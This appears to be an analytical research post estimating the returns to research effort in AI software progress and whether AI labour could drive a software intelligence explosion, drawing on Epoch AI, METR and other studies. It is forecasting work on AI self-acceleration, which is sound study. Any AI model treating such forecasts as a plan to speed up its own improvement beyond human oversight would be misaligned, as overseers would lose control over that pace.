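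Compute estimates for distilled models usually leave out another input, the compute used to train the teacher model, as Epoch AI points out. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. If a company trained the teacher only to produce the student, the total would be 103 percent of the teacher's compute, so distillation would have saved no training compute. If the company needed the teacher anyway, the student added only 3 percent.

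### Research, capital or running cost?

Purchased data is hard to classify because one purchase can serve several purposes. Designing a new kind of environment is research. If the company can train several generations of models in the finished environment, it resembles capital, such as a chip, though it loses value once models solve all its tasks. Paying graders to score one more batch of answers is closer to a running cost, like electricity. *My picture of the present in AI* separates data from research, listing higher spending on data and larger training runs as sources of AI progress distinct from better algorithms.

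The choice matters for r. Take the example above and suppose that software improves by 2 log points a year, of which 0.8 comes from buying more data:

| Treatment of data | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research input | 2 ÷ (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) | 1.6 |
| Running cost, with its gains removed too | (2 − 0.8) ÷ 1 | 1.2 |
| Gains counted, spending ignored | 2 ÷ 1 | 2.0 |

The 2.0 is simply an error, because it credits staff and compute with gains that the company bought elsewhere.

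Treating data as capital means counting the stock of environments instead of each year's purchases. In steady growth the two grow at the same rate, which again gives 1.6, but early on the stock grows faster. A company that spends $1 million, $2 million and $4 million in its first three years owns environments worth $1 million, $3 million and $7 million, if none of them lose value. Its spending doubles in the second year, but its stock triples. Using the stock would therefore give a lower r in the first years of a new kind of data.

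For a software intelligence explosion, the main question is whether AI could make the data itself. Epoch AI raises the possibility that building better environments is enough to drive one. If AI could expand the supply of data as easily as it expands other research labour, the relevant figure in the example would be 1.6, before any discount for fixed chips. If the data depended on a fixed supply of human experts, the return to everything else would be 0.75 × 1.6, or 1.2. This matches the running-cost figure only because the 0.8 is exactly what the equation attributes to data, and a measured contribution could differ.

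### AI's own labour

Research effort should also include the work of AI agents that do research. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they supplied 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. If an agent-hour were worth as much as a human hour, research labour per employee would have more than doubled in about two and a half months. If an agent-hour were worth a tenth of a human hour, the increase would be around 20 percent.

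No single exchange rate would work for every task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. These percentages don't show what share of all research the agents do, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over. In OpenAI's September data, very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. If so, total research input would grow more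 slowly than the agents' working hours.

Research effort can also be measured by spending. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day in August at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 by November. But this money pays for chips, so if a company's compute budget already includes the chips that run its agents, adding the agents' cost as labour counts the same input twice.

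Code output provides another estimate of research effort. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used economic models to convert this into "researcher uplift", the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has grown, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. The estimate is far below 8 because coding is only part of the job, and it assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents it as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

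### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI's contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about 11 weeks examining employee surveys and internal data on Anthropic's models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

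METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back, even though Anthropic's AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

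The estimate of a doubling depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Progress may also have been slower on messy tasks that can't be graded automatically. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

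METR's published measure is an index of capability, which depends on training compute as well as software. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why software progress must therefore have sped up by more than total progress. If training compute used to supply a third of the progress and still grows at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double. If compute used to supply half, software has to improve 3 times as fast.

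Cotra settles on a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times. She assumes labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times through labour alone would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour. She thinks the current labour multiple may be nearer 10, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own uplift at about 12.

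### Twice the progress with the same r

A faster pace doesn't by itself imply a higher r. Suppose r is 1.5, and ignore compute for experiments. At first, people do all the research, and their cumulative effort doubles every year. Then AI starts doing research too, and total cumulative effort quadruples every year while hiring continues as before.

| | People only | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of cumulative effort | 2-fold | 4-fold |
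| Yearly improvement in software | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| The same improvement in log points | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| r, counting all effort | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| r, counting only people | 1.5 | 3 |

Progress has doubled in log points because research input is growing twice as fast, and the returns are unchanged. An estimate based only on headcount would show r doubling to 3.

Keeping up the new pace takes more and more AI labour. If the laboratory starts with 100 person-years of past research, people alone would add 100, 200 and 400 over the next three years. For the total to quadruple each year, people and AI together have to add 300, 1,200 and 4,800. AI therefore has to multiply the yearly effort by 3, then 6, then 12. If that multiplier stayed at 3, software would get 8 times better in the first year, but only about 4 times better in the second and 3.3 times in the third. A single year of doubled progress,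 like the one METR studied, could fit either path.

Calculating r for Anthropic would require an independent measure of how fast its research input grew. Cotra's tenfold uplift isn't independent, because she inferred it from the speed-up by assuming how much labour contributes to progress. Dividing the speed-up by an input derived this way would largely reproduce her assumptions. The staff's figure of 12 doesn't have this problem, but it is an informal impression. If a twelvefold uplift had arrived within one year, it would have added 2.5 log points to the growth of research labour, about three times what hiring at the leading companies has added per year.

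Research effort also includes experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. After allowing for this, he estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50 percent, compared with METR's 80 percent. His estimate rests on an inference about what Anthropic would have done, since he derives the growth in chips from the incentive.

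One equation he uses makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour if experiment compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubled too. An r for all inputs is the same in both cases, as long as the denominator includes the extra chips. The return to labour alone is easier to get wrong, because no more chips could be bought if the stock of hardware were fixed. In this equation, doubling labour alone would speed up progress by only 46 percent.

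## What do data from 2024 to 2026 do to the estimates?

Most published values of r assume that software improves about threefold a year, a rate that comes from pretraining data ending in 2023. Newer estimates of this rate range from about 3 to 60 times a year, and all of them include at least some post-training. They raise r, but by much less than the rates have risen. With Ho and Whitfill's discount for compute, most estimates of the return to labour alone are still below 1.

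### Four newer rates

In its *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, Epoch AI combined 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. It then related the scores to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from one log point of compute, and b stands for the quality of the software. Models of different sizes within one family share the same algorithms and data, so Epoch AI found k by comparing them. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so software progress was

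0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 log points a year

or about sixfold. The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone would make the rate fourfold, and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold.

Scher, also in December 2025, estimated how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each of nine score levels on a broad index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any before them. The median level gave a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60, but it includes one level with a fall of 30,000-fold per year. Without that level, the average would be about 25-fold. His own overall estimate is 20-fold.

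Catching up is probably easier than moving the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. The leader of a software intelligence explosion would have nobody to copy. Rohin Shah added in the comments that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. He called the method unreliable, but when Scher predicted a 20-fold fall for one score level over the following year, Shah predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

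Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from METR's time horizon instead of a benchmark index. Their equation has the same structure as Epoch AI's:

growth of software = (growth of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth of training compute

The elasticity γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by one percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at 0.454 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log points a year, which requires effective compute to grow by 1.19 ÷ 0.454 = 2.62 log points a year. Their estimate that software contributed 1.265 log points a year, a 3.5-fold increase, implies that larger training runs contributed roughly the other 1.35.

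The fourth figure is a judgement by Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 pretraining study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper. He reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay on software progress, and his best guess was tenfold a year after counting all training compute, including post-training. He added that his number might change from day to day. As of late November, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject included no newer estimate.

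| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range | How much post-training it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | Scores reflect it, but compute figures mostly leave it out; no distilled models |
| Scher, December 2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 around his overall view of 20 | Scores reflect it at the highest reasoning effort; compute for post-training and for thinking is left out |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | 3.5 | 1.9–37 | Time horizons reflect it, but most of the period from 2019 to 2025 came before reasoning models |
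| Ho, February 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | Meant to cover all of it, including its compute |

None of the first three fully counts the compute used for post-training, which makes software progress look faster than it is. If developers went from almost no post-training compute to as much as they use for pretraining over two years, total training compute would grow by an extra 0.35 log points a year. A study that counts only pretraining would attribute that growth to software, so a true rate of 4.2-fold a year would appear as sixfold. Scher thinks that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in his data, which would make the error small. It could be larger for models such as Grok 4, which he singles out for its heavy post-training.

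### What the rates imply for r

The next table is a new calculation that divides each rate, in log points, by the growth of research input. It uses two measures of input from earlier sections: staff at the leading companies, which grew by 0.86 log points a year, and OpenAI's staff and compute combined, which grew by 1.15. The last two columns give the return to labour alone, first using Ho and Whitfill's labour share of about a third, then Davidson and Houlden's assumed share of one half.

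| Software progress per year | Log points | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | Labour alone, share of a third | Labour alone, share of a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.79 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 16-fold | 2.77 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 4.09 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

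Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate, raising that rate from 3-fold to 10-fold only about doubles r. Ho writes that his higher rate should raise r "several-fold", which is too much unless research input also grew more slowly than these figures suggest. The logarithm also narrows the uncertainty, but with staff and compute as the input, Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year still leaves r anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4.

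The staff-only column resembles a return to labour, but the gains it attributes to researchers also depended on a fast-growing supply of chips. The last two columns are the ones relevant to a software intelligence explosion.

In those columns, labour's share matters at least as much as the rate of progress. If the share is a third, software would have to improve about 33-fold a year for labour alone to have a return above 1, and if it is a half, about 9-fold would be enough. Whitfill and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill for a labour share of 0.67, but in Ho and Whitfill's own calculation 0.67 is the share of compute, so the labour and compute shares seem to have been swapped. If labour's share were 0.67, a 4.4-fold rate would be enough, and Epoch AI's sixfold rate would exceed that. Ho and Whitfill inferred their share from one company's budget, and nobody has measured it well enough to rule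 out any of these values.

### Progress has sped up since 2024

A single yearly rate also hides a change of pace. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether four measures of capability had accelerated:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the score in the *Rosetta Stone* paper
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
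- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past data closely.

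Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact pace remains uncertain.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on those conditions. The data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the fit could have missed a real change. Still, the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

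Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration. The *Rosetta Stone* paper dated it to April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 after it. The exact date deserves little weight, because when Epoch AI ran its method on artificial data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Epoch AI's later update, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, again found that the index grew faster from April 2024, by about 90 percent, and that METR's time horizon grew 40 percent faster from October 2024.

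The time horizon is the most familiar of these measures. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks to the test, it has doubled every 196 days over the long run (3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold). Some of the difference comes from the test. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a short forum post, points out that the previous version gave 165 days for the period since 2023, or 4.6-fold growth a year. The models hadn't changed, but METR had new tasks and new software for running them.

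On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the faster pace continued into 2026, with no second acceleration by September. The best score in Epoch AI's data was 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year. Converted to the same scale, the pace was roughly 8 to 10 points a year before the 2024 break and 16 to 20 after it.

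Cotra and Denain find a break in the trend of OpenAI's pretraining loss in February 2026, using 13 models scored on text from the company's own codebase. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 had a higher capability score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. The old figure of threefold a year may now be too low even for pretraining if better methods explain part of the recent fall in loss, but it could still be right if larger training runs explain the fall.

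### Why faster progress doesn't yet mean a higher r

Whitfill and colleagues' equation shows how much depends on the conversion from capability to software. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows by 1.93 log points a year. Keep γ at 0.454 and the growth of training compute at 1.35, and software progress comes to

1.93 ÷ 0.454 − 1.35 ≈ 2.9 log points a year

That is 18-fold, up from 3.5-fold. With staff and compute as the research input, r would rise from 1.1 to 2.5.

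But γ comes from models without reasoning training. If the horizons of reasoning models respond more strongly to effective compute, with a γ of 0.74, software progress is still 3.5-fold a year and r is still 1.1. The acceleration would then come entirely from how capability translates into longer tasks. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments make a higher γ plausible, because models with more pretraining gained more from reinforcement learning. However, Whitfill and colleagues saw some flattening among the largest models in their two families. A lower γ at large scale would imply software progress faster than 18-fold a year.

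Capability indexes have a similar problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. A rise from 150 to 160 on an index might be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 130 to 140, so an upward bend in the index may reflect its scale rather than the models. Expressing gains as training compute avoids arbitrary units, but the conversion works only if k or γ stays the same across the break.

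Larger training runs can also produce a jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises this possibility for Anthropic's Mythos model, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and may have been about five times as large. A company can reach a level of capability early by making one unusually big increase in compute, but it can't keep increasing compute at that rate. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of its rise may have been catching up. Neither explanation requires a change in the returns to research.

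Even when software really is improving faster, r rises only if research input hasn't sped up to match. AI assistance makes this hard to check. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineers 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. If all research labour had gained as much, it would have grown by an extra 0.13 log points in those few months, on top of hiring. Faster growth in research input could also explain the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic.

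The input growth rates in the table, 0.86 and 1.15, leave out this AI labour and come mainly from 2022 to 2025. Combining them with a software rate from 2026 would mismatch the periods, as the older estimates did, but in the opposite direction. With tenfold software progress a year, r is 2.0 if input grew by 1.15 log points a year, but only 1.5 if AI had already raised input growth to 1.5 log points a year.

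### Differences between developers

Some developers have better techniques and data than others, but most of these methods treat software quality as depending only on the date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this can bias the results in either direction, and Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own pretraining study.

Suppose one laboratory's software is five times as efficient as another's, and neither improves for two years. If the early models in a dataset come mostly from the less efficient laboratory and the later ones mostly from the more efficient one, the analysis will show fivefold progress, or 0.8 log points a year, when there was none. The bias can also hide progress if the best laboratories train the largest models, because an analyst may then credit compute with gains that came from those laboratories' better methods.

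Ho reports that, after correction, growth might be as much as nine times slower than his study found. That would cut the study's estimate from 1.1 log points a year to 0.12, an improvement of only 13 percent a year, and lower r to about 0.1. This is an extreme case, but r falls in direct proportion to the growth rate, so the logarithm does not reduce the effect of the correction here.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, addressed this problem by estimating a separate efficiency for each major developer. They used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. A likely reason for Microsoft's high figure is its small Phi models,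 which rely heavily on synthetic data. Even within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

After allowing for these differences, Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by the whole field had multiplied effective compute by 7.5. The midpoints of the early and late periods they compared are about 1.6 years apart, so effective compute grew about 3.5-fold a year. On a set of hard maths problems the gain was 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year. With staff and compute as the input, these yearly rates give r values of 1.1 and 1.3 respectively.

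This supports the lower estimates, since a method that separates each developer's advantage from the shared trend still finds progress of more than threefold a year. That figure may understate the leading companies' progress, because the analysis treats each developer's advantage as fixed for the whole period. If a company pulled further ahead through its own discoveries, the shared trend wouldn't include them. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

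Software can contribute a small share of progress and still have an r above 1, so an r above 1 is compatible with Mertens and colleagues' best-known result, which attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. The share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the top model of their first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the top model of their last. They estimate that training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between these two models, which makes a 7.5-fold improvement in software look minor. But the calculation of r uses only the 7.5-fold improvement and the time it took.

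The factor of 5,000 itself looks doubtful. Training Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so multiplying by 5,000 puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, but Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests that such estimates can be far too high.

### Progress that depends on scale

Larger training runs can also inflate the measured rate if older methods help more as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

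A study that compares the two runs would count the rise from 1.1 to 4 as 1.3 log points of software progress, even though the developer only bought more chips. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little between measurements, so little of the gain from scale gets counted as research.

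His argument applies better to companies' internal figures than to the rates in this section, which come from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI's method also assumes that better software brings the same benefit at every scale, because Epoch AI didn't have enough data to test this. The rates of 6 and 10 times a year could therefore include some progress that would stop if the amount of hardware were fixed. Davidson calls on companies to publish their measurements, which would show how much of the progress that is.

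### What if training compute was overestimated?

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some took far fewer, and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that the 10^26 limit covers post-training, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of reinforcement learning.

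Kaplan's statement seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, but the two claims concern different models and periods, and Anthropic has better information about its own compute. Neither claim is enough to calculate r. Suppose software supplied 70 percent of the growth in effective compute. Software would then have improved fivefold a year if training compute doubled each year, and 33-fold if training compute grew 4.5-fold. Kaplan's statement supports a high share for software, but we can't calculate the rate of software improvement from it without knowing how fast Anthropic's training compute grew.

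The effect of the overestimates on r depends on whether the error changed over time. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by a factor of three, growth rates stay the same and so does r. If the error grew, they overestimated the growth of training compute and underestimated software progress. Suppose the frontier's training compute appeared to grow 4.5-fold a year but really grew threefold. With the corrected growth rate, Epoch AI's method would give software progress of 9-fold a year instead of 6-fold, and r would rise from 1.6 to 1.9.

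In catch-up estimates, the error has the opposite effect. Suppose the first model to reach some score is thought to have used 10^26 operations but actually used 3 × 10^25, and a year later an open model with well-documented compute reaches the same score with 3 × 10^24. The compute needed appears to have fallen 33-fold, but the true fall is 10-fold. Correcting the error lowers r from 3.0 to 2.0. Scher left out many proprietary models because their compute was too uncertain. This limits the problem but creates a related one. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, as he thinks plausible, including it would have made the fall at that score level less steep.

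Errors in compute figures can also bias the estimates of k. Epoch AI took k from Llama models, whose compute Meta has disclosed, so errors in Claude's figures don't affect it. Mertens and colleagues estimated the effect of compute using models from all developers together. If the compute figures for the most capable models in such a dataset are too high, compute looks less effective than it is, and the estimated rate of software progress can be too high.

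Smaller training runs would leave more of a company's chips for experiments, which could raise research input and lower r. The effect is small, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs take only about a tenth of research compute. Even if the true share had fallen to almost nothing within a year, experiment compute would have grown by only about 0.1 log points more, lowering r from 1.9 to 1.8. The discount for fixed hardware still applies. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a model that takes little compute to train may have taken many experiments to design.

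## Does a young regime make returns look higher than they are?

Reasoning training has driven much of AI progress for only about two years. An estimate of r based on those years can be too high for four reasons: a one-time gain may fall in a short window, research effort in a new field starts near zero, developers were rapidly moving compute into reinforcement learning, and benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers. Other errors make r look too low, and some are just as large.

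### One gain in a short window

Here is an invented example. Pretraining methods improve by 1.1 log points a year and research staff grows by 0.86, so r is about 1.3. Then a new technique multiplies effective compute by 10, roughly Epoch AI's central figure for early reasoning models, and never gets any better. The gain is worth 2.3 log points, and its effect on r depends on how many years the researcher spreads it over:

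| Period studied | Software growth, log points a year | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | Labour alone, share of a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new technique | 1.10 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 18 months | 2.64 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 1.87 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 years | 1.48 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 12 years | 1.29 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The technique is the same in every row that includes it. The 18-month figure would describe the long run only if an equally large gain arrived every 18 months. The choice of period can also determine whether the estimate is above or below the threshold. In the last column, the return to labour alone is above 1 only in the shortest window.

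Researchers are also more likely to study a period when something unusual happened. For example, someone who measures progress from just before o1 to a year after it has chosen a window that contains the jump.

However, progress since 2024 looks more like faster growth than a single jump, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models also improved faster than other models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring METR's time horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt found no very large jumps, but the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

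Data on Anthropic suggest both a jump in capability and a steeper trend after it. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user replotted METR's capability data on the company and found that a jump with the large Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. If this combination is right, some of the doubled pace that METR reported came from a jump that may not recur, and the lasting speed-up is smaller than METR's figure.

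Much of the recent trend also depends on written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long a task models can complete without writing out steps in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That horizon has doubled about once a year, compared with every 196 days for METR's ordinary measure over the long run. The two measures don't separate old methods from new ones, because reasoning training may also help a model that answers immediately. But if gains from written reasoning ran out, the ordinary trend would probably slow a good deal.

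### A new field has little past work

The ratio of growth rates gives the right r only when cumulative effort grows as fast as yearly effort. In a new field, cumulative effort grows faster than yearly effort because it starts near zero.

Suppose a new field has no earlier work to build on. Its researchers start out doing 100 person-years of work a year, and this pace grows by 0.86 log points a year.

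| | Month 6 | Month 30 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pace, person-years a year | 154 | 858 | 5.6-fold | 2.5 |
| All work so far, person-years | 62 | 882 | 14-fold | 3.8 |

If the field's true r is 1, its software improves 14-fold, or 3.8 doublings. A researcher who divides this by the 2.5 doublings in yearly effort gets about 1.5, which overstates the field's true r by about half, assuming no effort is duplicated. The error shrinks as past work accumulates, and is only 6 percent over the next two years, from month 30 to month 54.

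Adding this field to an older one makes the error proportionally smaller. In the example, the new field contributes 1.32 log points a year during its first measured period, but would contribute 0.86 once its growth became steady. Adding the 1.1 log points from pretraining and dividing by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 2.8 for the first period and 2.3 for steady growth, so the early estimate is about a quarter too high.

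Such an error can be large. In the Stockfish data, the ratio of growth rates was almost three times the fitted r, largely because of a fast early phase.

It is less clear that reasoning research started from nothing. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning had already produced strong players of Go and StarCraft II. Researchers had also tried to improve language models' reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations, with only modest success. If the field in the example had inherited just 100 useful person-years, its total would have grown from 162 to 982, or 2.6 doublings, and the shortcut's estimate would be only 5 percent too high. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on how much of the older work was useful, which nobody has measured.

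### More compute for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning began with a tiny share of training compute. In 2025, The Decoder put typical reasoning phases at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, while the largest training runs, such as the one for Grok 3, took more than 10^26. Developers were increasing reasoning compute about tenfold every three to five months. At first, these increases added little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent.

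This makes it easy to mistake gains from a larger budget for gains from better ideas. Suppose that every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is as useful as doubling pretraining compute. Suppose also that, over two years, a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent, and researchers discover nothing new.

- The 100-fold increase is worth a factor of 4.
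- Total training compute only doubles, from 1.01 units to 2.
- A study that counts all of this compute attributes the remaining factor of 2 to software, which is 0.35 log points a year. With staff growth of 0.86, r is 0.4 higher.
- A study that counts only pretraining compute attributes the whole factor of 4 to software, and r is 0.8 higher.

Counting post-training compute therefore removes only half of the error in this example. The other half comes from moving compute to a more productive use. That move is arguably software progress, since the developer gets more from the same total compute, and somebody had to discover that reinforcement learning was worth the money. But once reinforcement learning has a large share of the budget, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total, and this source of progress disappears even if the researchers are as productive as before.

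The size of the effect depends on how much a model improves with extra reinforcement learning compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, credits 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models, all on the GPT-4o base, to post-training and more reinforcement learning compute, but this doesn't separate better methods from larger runs. Ord thinks the returns to larger runs are poor. By his estimate, as Epoch AI summarizes it in a reply to him, it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. If he is right, less of the improvement came from the growth in reinforcement learning compute, and the bias is smaller than in the illustration. Epoch AI considers the data behind his estimate thin.

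### Tests with checkable answers

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as well specified and automatically scored. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

A lower score on messy work doesn't by itself change r. If the time horizon on real work were always a thirtieth of the horizon on METR's tasks, both would grow at the same rate and give the same r. The estimate is too high only if the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than the horizon on METR's tasks.

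The evidence is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which would leave r about the same. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than projected, which matters more for r.

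Naam's comparison has three weaknesses. He set the companies' data against horizons that were extrapolated from a capability index rather than measured directly by METR. Staff choose which tasks to give the models, and if they hand over harder work as the models improve, the internal horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability. And four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

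METR has begun to test judgement as well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. The staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have made some progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But we can't estimate a growth rate from a few tasks with ratings like these.

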